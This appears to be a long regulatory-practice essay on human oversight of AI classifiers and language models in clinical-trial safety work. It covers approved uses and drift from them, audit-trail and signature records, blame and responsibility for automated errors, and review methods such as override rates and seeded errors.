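| Model risk | Decision consequence high, model influence low, model risk medium. |
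| Re-approval | Required before any change to the model or its settings, including a vendor's change to an underlying model; before any new population, language or form; and before any use not listed as permitted. Also required if the tool or the review falls below standard, and in any case after 12 months. |

The percentages and time limits are only illustrations, but the standard needs both parts. In the earlier example, the tool misses four of 200 serious events a month, or 2%. If the physician notices 80% of the wrong labels, 0.4% of serious events are still missed, which is well within the limit. If she starts to skim and notices only 20%, 1.6% are missed and the sponsor has to re-approve the use. The tool's own miss rate is 2% in both cases, so a standard for the software alone would not detect the change. The sponsor also needs a way to find events that both the tool and the physician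 missed, such as having someone else reread a sample of reports.

The rule about later facts limits arguments from hindsight. If a participant goes home with mild chest pain and dies two days later, "not serious" was still the correct label for the first report, because that report did not describe a serious event. The death goes in a follow-up report, which gets its own label. The sponsor may still ask whether anyone could have acted sooner, even if the tool was right.

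This version of the use case saves the physician almost no time, because she still reads every report in full. The tool is a second check that may catch a hospital stay she overlooked. A sponsor that bought the classifier to save time should write a different statement, with evidence to support spending less time on reading.

### When the label starts to set the reading order

Suppose that a few months later the physician has a backlog of 250 reports, and a manager asks the software team to sort the queue to put reports labeled "serious" first. The model and the labels don't change, and the physician still reads every report.

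With 20 working days in a month, about 50 reports arrive each day, and she reads 50. When she reads them in order of arrival, each report waits five working days. After the change, she reads the roughly ten new reports labelled "serious" on the day they arrive, which leaves time for about 40 others. A report labelled "not serious" then waits just over six working days. Each month, she sees 196 serious events about five working days sooner, and the four wrongly labelled "not serious" about a day later.

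This could well be a good trade, but the label now helps to answer a different question, which the sponsor has never assessed.

| | Approved use | Reading order |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does this report describe a serious event? | Which reports can wait? |
| Other evidence | The physician's full reading and the investigator's judgement | None until the wait is over |
| Model influence | Low | High |
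| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |

Under both the approved use and the new one, the physician can correct a wrong label by reading the report, but under the new use she cannot undo the delay before she reads it. During that delay, the sponsor may miss the deadline for telling regulators. The case now resembles Drug A, where a model alone determined who received less attention.

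The average also doesn't show how the risk grows with the backlog. If the backlog doubles to 500, a report labelled "not serious" waits more than 12 working days, while one labelled "serious" is still read the same day, so a manager who tracks only the "serious" reports would see no problem. The physician may also read less accurately, because sorting puts the reports labelled "not serious" in long runs, where the few serious events are easier to miss.

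The sponsor could lower the influence again by adding evidence, one of FDA's options at step 7. For example, a report could go to the front of the queue if either the tool or the investigator judged the event serious. If investigators had recognised three of the four events that the tool missed, only one a month would still wait. The sponsor could also set a maximum wait of two working days for every report, though it would have to pay for enough physician time to meet that limit. Either change needs a new statement and a new rating before it takes effect.

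### How use drifts from what the sponsor approved

The manager in that example made a request that somebody could refuse. But use often changes in smaller steps, which people may not think of as changes to the tool.

Suppose a sponsor approves a language model to summarise monitors' reports on 40 hospitals, and monitors use the summaries to prepare for visits. The tool's text box accepts any request, so one monitor asks which five hospitals look worst and forwards the answer to a colleague. The list is convenient, and within a few months the head of monitoring is using it to plan visits, so a tool approved for summarising reports is now being used to rank hospitals.

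The sponsor tested whether each summary was faithful to its source report, but not whether the model could compare hospitals. A hospital may move up the list because its monitor writes bluntly, while one with worse problems stays near the bottom because its monitor is more tactful. People reading the list cannot easily notice this. The decision consequence now includes leaving a badly run hospital unvisited, so a faithful summary is no longer enough.

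Ordinary change control would probably miss the shift, because it starts when somebody alters the software. FDA's draft has a similar weakness, because its maintenance advice deals mainly with changes to a model, its inputs and its performance, and uses manufacturing as the example. The framework implies that a new question needs a new context of use, but the draft does not explain how a company would learn that its staff had begun to ask one. FDA adapted the framework's main ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, and people rarely put those models to new uses informally.

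Generative AI makes it harder to keep a tool within its defined use. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices, FDA named uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as a risk of generative AI, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026). FDA also raised the issue that device makers have limited visibility into the third-party models underlying their products.

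The opposite kind of drift occurs when people keep using a tool in the same way but its behaviour changes. For example, a vendor might replace the language model inside the safety classifier while the product's name, screen and sponsor approval stay the same. The new version might be more accurate overall but treat "kept overnight for observation" as a clinic visit. Some of what the physician has learned about where the old version tended to fail might no longer apply.

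Sponsors may not be able to detect such an update. Al-Faruque reports that BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, told FDA that vendors often develop, train and maintain the models used in sponsors' studies, and that sponsors lack full access to them. A re-approval trigger for vendor updates therefore works reliably only if the contract requires the vendor to give notice. The contract should also let the sponsor keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and the software should record which version produced each label.

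The test needs enough serious events. If the new version misses two of 100, the miss rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the sponsor cannot tell whether the tool meets its 4% limit. If it misses ten of 500, the interval is about 1% to 3.7%, and the sponsor can reasonably conclude that it does. At 200 serious events a month, collecting 500 takes two and a half months, so the sponsor should build the test set before it needs one, from reports that the vendor has never used for training. The sponsor should also read every report on which the two versions differ, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different reports.

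### Too narrow to be useful, or too broad to constrain anyone

Narrow use cases can slow down good work. To avoid unnecessary delays to useful tools, BIO asked FDA to state that sponsors need not submit a credibility plan or report for models with little or no risk. Delay also affects participants. In the reading-order example, for every week that a committee spends considering the change, about 49 serious events reach the physician five days later than they could have. Staff who expect a long wait may also stop asking for changes, or paste reports into a general chatbot that no statement covers.

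Much of this burden comes from treating every change alike. Under FDA's draft, the agency may request only minimal information about certain low-risk models. A tool that polishes training slides needs only an owner and a few lines describing its use. For riskier tools, the sponsor can agree in advance which changes qualify for a quick decision. FDA points manufacturers to a similar arrangement in ICH Q12, an international guideline on managing changes to medicines after approval. There, a company can settle in advance which changes it may make without submitting them first. A trial sponsor might let the head of drug safety add another heart failure trial within two days, provided the population, language and form are the same. It might reserve full re-approval for a new question, such as which reports can wait.

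A harder objection to answer is that companies will write their statements too broadly to constrain anything. "Supports safety physicians in processing adverse-event reports, subject to human oversight" would permit the approved use, the sorted queue and perhaps automatic closure of reports with a monthly sample checked. The statement's author has a strong reason to prefer such wording, because it makes re-approval almost unnecessary. A quick way to test a draft is to give two colleagues ten plausible uses and ask each separately which ones it permits. If their answers differ, or if they find that it forbids none of the uses, reviewers will have the same trouble later.

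Broad wording should also require more work at the start. A sponsor that rates a statement by the riskiest use it permits would have to rate this one as high risk and produce evidence for the sorted queue and automatic closure as well as the label. Most companies would find it easier to write a narrower statement. But this only works if the sponsor rates the statement honestly, and FDA may never see the rating. For the safety monitoring of marketed medicines, according to the draft, companies generally keep such documents themselves and show them to the agency on request, such as during an inspection. So the first person who can reject a vague statement is usually a colleague in the sponsor's own quality unit.

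## Recording who decided, when and why

A use case names the decision owner before anyone uses the tool. Each decision then needs its own record. Ordinary trial software already stores the safety physician's name and the time of her decision, but it usually stores much less about what she looked at and why she agreed.

### The ALCOA principles

Inspectors judge whether records are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) uses an extended list, ALCOA++, which adds five principles. The table applies all ten to a seriousness decision.

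| Principle | What it means for the safety physician's decision |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The file identifies the software that produced the label and the physician who decided. |
| Legible | People can still read the report, the label and the reason in their original context. |
| Contemporaneous | She records the decision when she makes it, and the system sets the time. |
| Original | The file keeps the report and label as she saw them, or a certified copy. |
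| Accurate | The record matches what she saw and did. |
| Complete | It holds enough to reconstruct the decision. |
| Consistent | "Serious" has the same definition throughout, and the entries do not contradict each other. |
| Enduring | The record stays intact for as long as the rules require. |
| Available when needed | An inspector can see it on request. |
| Traceable | Any later change is visible and, if necessary, explained. |

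Under the guideline, data can be attributable to a person, a system or both. The name, time and reason are metadata, which give other data their context. EMA treats metadata as part of the original record and warns that losing them can make the data unusable.

The guideline covers AI used to code medical events, determine trial eligibility and adjudicate outcomes. For now, only its general requirements for computerised systems apply to these tools, though a later annex may address AI specifically.

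### What a signature means under Part 11

21 CFR Part 11 (FDA, 2024) sets the conditions for treating electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. The rule dates from 1997 and applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, including those for trials. FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) provides guidance for trials in question-and-answer form.

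A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". This wording still appeared in eCFR's *Signature manifestations* in June 2026. Each signature must belong to one person, and the system must link it to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another record.

Companies often fail to define what a reviewer's signature means. A reader of a question-and-answer column in the trade magazine BioPharm International described an auditor's complaint about documents with up to ten reviewers. The company gave the reviewers' names and titles but had not defined what each one reviewed. A protocol drafted by AI could easily have the same problem. The statistician, the physician and the quality manager might all sign for "review", each assuming that someone else had compared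 the dose table with its source.

Part 11 also permits fast signing. Someone who has signed once with, say, a user name and password can sign further records in the same session with the password alone. The physician could sign 50 labels in a few minutes without breaking this rule. EMA is stricter about how investigators sign off trial data. Its guideline warns that batch signing undermines thorough review, and that a single signature just before the database closes will rarely be enough. Those passages concern data from trial sites, but the same objection applies to signing AI labels in batches.

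### What an audit trail leaves out

An audit trail is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted an entry. According to EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026), ICH E6(R3) requires sponsors to keep one for the first entry of data and every later change. FDA's rule covers the date and time of each action and forbids changes that hide earlier information, but it does not require a reason for a change. EMA's guideline adds the reason "where applicable".

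That wording works well for a corrected blood pressure reading but poorly for an AI label, because accepting a label doesn't change a value. If the software asks for a reason only when someone alters a value, the physician must justify her overrides but never her acceptances. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports a month, the tool wrongly labels four as "not serious". If she corrects three, the sponsor gets three written reasons and 997 approvals without reasons, including the approval of the missed event. The prompt also makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, which encourages a physician with a backlog to accept the label.

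An audit trail may also omit what she saw. In Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri lists what an organisation may be unable to show six months after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation:

- what the clinician saw, including the confidence score
- which version of the model produced the recommendation
- what other information was available
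- whether the clinician could still intervene

Royce Priem, another participant, points out that nobody can later reconstruct the clinician's view or chance to intervene, so the system must record both at the time. The technical point is sound, because the classifier may label the same report differently a year later if the vendor has updated the model. However, nobody in the discussion offers data on how many organisations have the problem, and Phiri has since developed a commercial-sounding framework for such records.

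### Two records for one safety report

A sufficient record has nine fields: the use case, the tool version, the input, the output, the evidence consulted, the decision, the reason, the person and the time. Software can fill in most of them automatically.

Suppose a site reports mild dizziness in a trial participant, who "attended hospital late on Sunday and was sent home on Monday". The classifier labels the report "not serious". Under this trial's protocol, admission to a ward makes an event serious, while treatment in the emergency department alone does not. It is unclear from the report which happened, so the physician asks the site. The table gives the record she would write for each possible answer.

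| Field | If she accepts the label | If she overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Seriousness label for adverse-event reports, version 1 | The same |
| Tool version | Classifier 3.2 | The same |
| Input | Report 0412, first version, two pages, no hospital records attached | The same |
| Output | "Not serious", confidence 91% | The same |
| Evidence consulted | Full narrative; investigator's judgement ("not serious"); site's email of 10:20 | The same, with a different email |
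| Decision | Not serious | Serious |
| Reason | "Narrative unclear about admission. Site confirms she left the emergency department at 01:30 and no ward admitted her. No other criterion applies." | "Site confirms that cardiology admitted her at 00:40 and discharged her at 11:00. Admission meets the protocol's definition, though the dizziness was mild. The report did not mention it." |
| Person | Dr A. Lind, safety physician on duty, signing for the seriousness decision | The same |
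| Time, 13 October 2026 | Own view ("unclear") 09:52; label opened 09:53; signed 10:24 | The same |
| Empty version of the reason | "Reviewed, agree." | "Reviewed, changed to serious." |

Dr Lind could have written "Reviewed, agree" without opening the report. Her full reason includes a departure time that she could only have learned from the site, and an inspector can check that time against the email.

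The empty override causes a different problem, because someone looking for faults in the classifier would probably count it as an error even though the label was right. Under the use case, a label is judged against the facts in the report, and this report did not mention the admission. The fault lay in the site's narrative. With the full reason on file, the sponsor would know to ask the site for clearer reports, instead of asking the vendor to repair a tool that had worked.

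The three recorded times show whether Dr Lind followed the use case, which requires her to read the report before opening the label. They don't prove that she read the report attentively. Software can log that a document was open for four minutes, but she may have been on the phone for three of them.

### Why the reason has to come before the outcome

Suppose instead that Dr Lind accepts the label on Tuesday and writes no reason. On Friday the participant collapses with a dangerous heart rhythm, and a manager asks why nobody treated the dizziness as serious. Dr Lind now writes that the site had ruled out an admission.

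Her account may be true, but by Friday she knows which facts matter, and she may honestly remember giving them more thought than she did. She also has an interest in appearing careful. Someone who wanted to blame the tool could use the same events to argue that she had relied on the classifier's high confidence. A reader has no good way to choose between the two accounts, because both fit everything now known.

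Good outcomes cause the same problem, though fewer people notice. If the participant recovers, carelessly accepting the AI's output looks like sound judgement, and nobody asks why the reviewer accepted it.

A reason written on Tuesday can still be wrong or badly argued, but Dr Lind cannot have written it to fit Friday's collapse. For that date to be reliable, the system has to set the time itself. Under EMA's guideline, users should not be able to alter the clock used for timestamps. People forget things, so the software should accept late additions, provided it marks them as late and keeps the first entry visible.

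Even when a physician writes her reason before the outcome is known, she may have fitted it to the label. She can glance at the label, agree and then compose a respectable reason. The record above therefore includes her own view from before she opened the label. In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki suggests also recording what the clinician was trying to protect, because "clinical judgment" can justify almost any result in retrospect. For a seriousness decision, the protocol's definition largely establishes that already. Recording the aim would be more useful for choosing hospitals, where a team might be pursuing speed, data quality or a wider mix of patients.

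### Stock phrases and reasons drafted by AI

Someone who has to write hundreds of reasons a month will start to reuse them. "No seriousness criteria met" is true of most reports the tool labels "not serious", so repeating it isn't dishonest. There may be little to add about a headache that passed by evening. Standard wording also makes reasons easier to count and compare.

A standard phrase becomes a problem when it replaces the fact that decided the case. One test is whether the sentence would still be true under a different report. "No seriousness criteria met" often would be, while "left the emergency department at 01:30" would not. A sponsor can have the physician pick a standard phrase and then mark the line in the report that supports it. This takes a few seconds and is hard to do without finding the line.

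AI drafting is a more serious threat to the record. A language model could read report 0412 and write a fluent paragraph explaining why the event is not serious, citing the correct criterion. If Dr Lind signs it, the file will contain a better-written reason than she would have produced herself, though she may not have thought about the case at all. A poor review could therefore leave the most convincing record. The paragraph is also output from the tool, so it is not evidence that somebody checked the tool.

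Under EMA's guideline, software should not pre-fill fields in the forms that collect trial data, unless it calculates the value from earlier entries and nobody can edit it. This rule predates AI-drafted reasons and doesn't mention them, but the same objection seems to apply to a reason that appears in the box before the physician has decided.

Some help from a model can be justified. A physician working in her second language may write clearer English with it, and one who is short of time may otherwise write nothing. Remy Wehrung argues on the forum that AI agents could capture the context of decisions automatically, since people will not document everything at scale. Shiraki replies that such agents can confirm that a step took place but cannot supply a person's reasoning if nobody recorded it. This suggests a workable division in which software fills in the version, input, output and times,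 while the physician enters the deciding fact in her own words before any model works on the text. If a model then polishes her sentence, the file keeps both the original and the edited one.

### The moral crumple zone

A good record identifies who made a decision, but it may still be unfair to blame that person if the decision turns out badly.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

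One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. Early news coverage focused on human error.

In Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the pilots' position is closer to a reviewer's. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. A sponsor can put a physician in the same position if it validates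 the classifier separately and requires her to check every label, because every missed event then counts as her error by definition.

Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. She also writes about American public perceptions and does not address legal liability.

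Elish's most recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, did end in court. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Her lawyers had argued that Uber should share responsibility, partly because it had not required a second employee in the car. But IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* also reports that she was on her phone when the car crashed. The outcome fits Elish's pattern because only the person nearest the accident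 was convicted, but Vasquez had some control and did not use it.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Blame went to the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. A missed safety report in a trial would probably also come to light slowly, which should help the physician. But unlike the technicians, she could have read the report and found the error, and her signature would identify her to investigators on the first day.

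Part 11 requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. The stated aim is to deter falsified records. Dr Lind should certainly answer for the truth of what she signs, but Part 11 does not settle whether she should also answer for a poor classifier.

### Many hands and one signature

Blame can also spread so widely that nobody is held responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called this the problem of many hands. Suppose Dr Lind wrongly accepts the label on report 0412. Several parties contributed to the mistake, and each can blame another. The site wrote an ambiguous narrative. The vendor released a version of the classifier that treats "sent home" as proof that the patient was not admitted. The CRO doubled the number of reports in Dr Lind's queue, and the sponsor approved the tool without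 testing that phrase.

Citeline's *AI And The 'Diffusion' Of Responsibilities In Decentralized Trials* applies the idea to trials that collect much of their data away from hospitals. It reports that experts think current guidelines point in the right direction but aren't specific enough about AI. The law makes sponsors and investigators ultimately responsible, but it doesn't specify who at the sponsor is accountable for choosing the classifier.

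The two problems can occur together. When many people have shaped a decision but only one has signed it, the signer is easier to blame because responsibility is spread among the others.

### Naming the person who approved the tool

The best reply to Elish is to hold people responsible for what they had the power to decide, and to name them in the record only for that decision. Part 11 already makes this possible by requiring each signature to state its meaning.

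For report 0412, the file could link to four signatures:

- The investigator signs for the account of what happened to the participant.
- The head of drug safety signs for approving the use case, with the date and the test results he relied on.
- The system owner, the person responsible for running the software, signs for installing classifier 3.2 and for the test that preceded it.
- Dr Lind signs for the decision that the event was or was not serious.

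This requires no extra typing from her. The use case and tool version in her record link it to the two approvals, which other people signed once, months earlier.

If the site had told her about the admission and she still accepted the label, the mistake would be hers. If the system owner installed a new version without testing it, he would be responsible for the missing test even if she also overlooked a fact in the report. If somebody cut her reading time to one minute per report, the file should name that person too. Her working conditions determine whether she has enough time and authority to disagree, and a record that leaves out the people who set those conditions will make her look more powerful than she was.

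Requiring more signatures can also make each signer less careful. The head of drug safety may approve a weak tool because a physician checks every label, while the physician trusts the label because the head of drug safety approved the tool. Each approver should therefore record what the approval relies on. If the head of drug safety writes "acceptable only if physicians catch at least 80% of missed serious events", someone can test that claim, and he is accountable if nobody does.

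None of this prevents a manager from starting with the last name in the chain. It does give that person documents to point to.

### Which decisions need a written reason

Writing records takes time away from the review they are supposed to document. In *Human in the Middle*, a conference paper from the drug developer Formation Bio, Hullings and White propose documenting the rationale at every step. If Dr Lind needs a minute to write each reason, 1,000 reports a month add almost 17 hours of writing to about 83 hours of reading. She would very likely recover that time by reading less or by writing "reviewed, agree" instead of a reason.

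The rules allow a lighter approach. EMA slides on data governance describe processes that focus on critical data, with proportionate documentation. Hullings and White themselves want full expert review for safety data and lighter checks for internal dashboards.

A sensible rule is to require a written reason when a later reader could not work it out from the rest of the file. Nobody needs an explanation of why a death is serious. The sponsor might require a sentence for every override, and for any report that stays "not serious" when the narrative mentions a hospital or the investigator disagrees with the label. If this came to 150 reports a month, the writing would take two and a half hours. The software could also request a reason for a random tenth of the other 850, immediately after she decides, which would add less than an hour and a half. She would not know in advance which reports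 it would pick, so she would need to have a reason for all of them. The total would equal about 5% of her reading time.

| Decision | Written reason | Logged action only |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness label | Overrides, hospital visits left as "not serious", disagreement with the investigator, a random sample | Other acceptances |
| Hospital ranking | Each hospital added or dropped against the ranking, and one reason for accepting the rest | Viewing or sorting the scores |
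| Flag on anomalous data | Dismissing a flag that concerns safety or the trial's main result | Sending the site a query, dismissing minor flags |
| AI-drafted document | Approving a protocol or consent form, with the sources checked | Edits to early drafts, approval of training slides |

Teams that draft documents with AI must also decide how much of the conversation to keep. *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (BioPharm International, 2026), written after the Purolea letter by a quality lead at the drug company Takeda and the head of a software firm, argues that manufacturers need not keep every informal prompt. They should keep the approved source documents, the reviewer's main checks, the changes made before approval and the version history. The article adds that if a company relies on the AI workspace to show who reviewed or approved something, Part 11 may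 apply to the workspace too, and the company should settle whether it does before an inspector raises it. The same approach would suit a trial protocol.

No one makes an individual decision about data that an anomaly detector never flags, so there is none to record. A monitor who didn't see a value cannot have accepted it, and a signature covering the whole database would falsely imply that they had. The person who approved the detector and its flagging threshold is responsible for those values, so the written reason for accepting them belongs in that approval.

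## What a routine oversight review should check

Dr Lind's record for report 0412 shows how she made one decision, but it cannot show whether she and her colleagues still catch the classifier's mistakes, because a missed error looks like any other approval in the file. To find out, the sponsor needs an oversight review, a scheduled examination of whether human review of a tool still works. The people who run it look at hundreds of decisions together and have to create some of the evidence themselves.

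Usage metrics, such as logins, outputs viewed, acceptance rate and time saved, are much easier to collect because software produces them automatically. They measure how much people use a tool, and this activity is easy to mistake for oversight. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who rejects a job candidate with one click because an automated process gave a low score. A usage log would count that click as a human decision. The regulator found that many employers called such tools decision support although there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

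### Why the override rate can mislead

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, calls it "particularly informative". According to the chapter, a high rate means either that the tool is inaccurate and users have noticed, or that the workflow presents good outputs badly. A low or falling rate is harder to interpret.

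Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

- override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*
- residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Residual errors are wrong outputs that pass human review and that people then act on. The table covers three different months, each with 1,000 safety reports and *f* at 1%. The tool is less accurate here than in the earlier examples, where it mislabelled four reports in 1,000.

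| | Careful review | Failing review | Careful review of a better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate (*e*) | 2% | 2% | 0.65% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Overrides | About 28 | About 16 | About 16 |
| Errors that pass | 2 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |

In the first month, physicians correct 18 of the 20 wrong labels and wrongly change about ten of the 980 correct ones. If they then start to skim, they correct only six of the wrong labels, and overrides fall to 16. Overrides also fall to 16 if the physicians stay careful and the vendor improves the tool. A manager would see an acceptance rate of 98.4% in both cases, but 14 wrong labels go uncorrected when physicians skim and fewer than one when the tool improves. If the dashboard also reported time saved, skimming would probably look better than careful review.

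The override rate still has some use as an alarm. If the average were still 28 overrides a month, a month with 16 or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. The fall is a good reason to investigate, though the count does not show why it happened.

The tool's accuracy cannot settle the question either. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes setting the level of human oversight partly by metrics such as accuracy and recall, but those metrics would be identical in the first two months. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

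A sponsor also has to measure *d* itself rather than rely on reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing. The same paper describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. The study concerned software, but a physician who misses a hospital stay has no more reason to feel unsure than those participants did.

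### Nine checks

No single check separates the three months reliably, so a full review combines several.

| Check | What to measure | A bad result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Share of planted wrong outputs that reviewers catch | A lower share than the sponsor assumed when it approved the tool | Add a second reader for that type of output until someone finds the cause |
| Blind re-review | Errors in a random sample of accepted outputs | More errors than the use case allows | Re-read the other accepted outputs of that kind and correct the cases |
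| Correctness of overrides | Share of changes that were right | Reviewers often change correct outputs | Clarify the standard or retrain the reviewers |
| Review time against task length | Minutes per output, by length | Long reports take no longer than short ones | Re-read the fastest approvals and examine the workload |
| Written reasons | Whether a sample of reasons gives the deciding fact | One phrase covers very different reports | Discuss examples with the reviewers and change the form |
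| Use outside the approved case | Where outputs go and what people do with them | An output feeds a decision that the use case does not list | Stop the use until the sponsor has approved it |
| Changes in tool or data | Software versions, and labels by hospital, language and form | An unannounced version, or one hospital with unusual labels | Test the tool again on the affected reports |
| Unresolved escalations | Number and age of open complaints | The same complaint returns without a decision | Give it an owner and a deadline |
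| Later outcomes | Accepted outputs that later evidence contradicts | A missed event that was visible in the original report | Find out whether the tool, the reviewer or both failed |

Several of these also appear in the ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for organisations whose AI tools make decisions about people. It calls for a documented sampling method and sample size, stated tolerances for error, a log of overrides with reasons, and a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions. It implements data protection law and does not bind anyone running a trial under GxP rules, but a sponsor could use much of it.

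### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that somebody places among the real ones. Because the sponsor knows the right answer, it can calculate *d* directly.

Suppose the sponsor plants 50 wrong labels over three months and the physicians catch 45. The estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. If they catch only 15, the estimate is 30%, with an interval from 18% to 45%. These intervals don't overlap, so 50 planted labels are enough to distinguish the careful review from the failing one.

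Fifty seeds are not enough to detect a small decline. If the physicians catch 40 in the next quarter, the interval is 66% to 90%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the sponsor needs about 200 seeds in each period. The head of drug safety may also have approved the tool on condition that physicians catch at least 80% of its errors. Catching 45 out of 50 does not quite establish that, because the lower limit is 78%, so they would have to catch 46.

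Seeding also changes what it measures. In a month with 20 real errors, 17 planted ones almost double the number of wrong labels, and people find targets more easily when they are more common. The measured value of *d* applies to a department that keeps seeding. If the sponsor stops, physicians may go back to catching fewer errors.

### What airports have learned from planted images

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principles of the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. The most extensive evidence here comes from airports, where software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. This technique, called threat image projection, is typically used on 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspected item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

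Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to compare screeners fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners detected fewer than 90% of them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but when a score has consequences for the screener, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and above 0.9 is preferable.

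The researchers found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described the gain from using more images well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability rises from 0.7 with 100 images to 0.82 with 200, and reaching 0.9 takes about 400. If four safety physicians share 17 seeds a month, each needs about two years to see 100. Reliability also depends on how much people differ, so the airport numbers may not apply to a safety department. The sponsor should still use seeding to judge the review process as a whole, but not to rank individual physicians.

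Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' planted-image scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-image score, the odds of finding the real item rose by almost half. But the detection rate in the covert tests averaged 79%, lower than for planted images. A sponsor should likewise expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

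Over the four years, detection of planted images rose towards 90%, and the scores became less useful for distinguishing between screeners. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

Some planted images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Items projected into a closed bag were much more convincing than those projected among loose belongings in a tray. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons.

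*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that some airports' new X-ray machines had run for an extended period with image projection switched off because the software was incompatible. In one year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no regular process for noticing. A sponsor that relies on seeding needs someone to confirm each month that the seeded items were inserted.

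After the audit, the TSA analysed several months of results. According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that planted images help keep staff vigilant but do not help it design training, because the images appear at random. A sponsor could learn more by planning which reports to plant. For example, it could plant ten reports in which the hospital stay appears only in the last paragraph and ten in which the wording is ambiguous, and compare the results.

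### Planting errors in trial work

The ICO's checklist lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option to consider. Medicine has at least one precedent. Evans and colleagues added mammograms to a clinic's normal work, though these were real cases and not faulty AI outputs.

The sponsor can remove most of the deception involved in seeding by telling physicians in advance that it plants errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results. It only has to conceal which reports contain the errors. The screeners in the European study knew about the planted images, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests.

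A physician who fears being penalized for a bad score can catch every seed by calling every doubtful event serious. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners did something similar. The sponsor can guard against this by also planting correct labels on borderline reports and counting how many the physicians wrongly change.

At five minutes each, 17 seeds take 85 minutes a month, less than 2% of the physicians' reading time. Preparing the seeds takes longer, because each one has to look real and have an answer that experts agree on.

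The best material is probably real errors the tool has made, disguised with new dates and identifiers. The collection should include errors found only through re-review or a later outcome, because past overrides contain only errors that somebody noticed, and using them alone would overstate how well the physicians catch errors.

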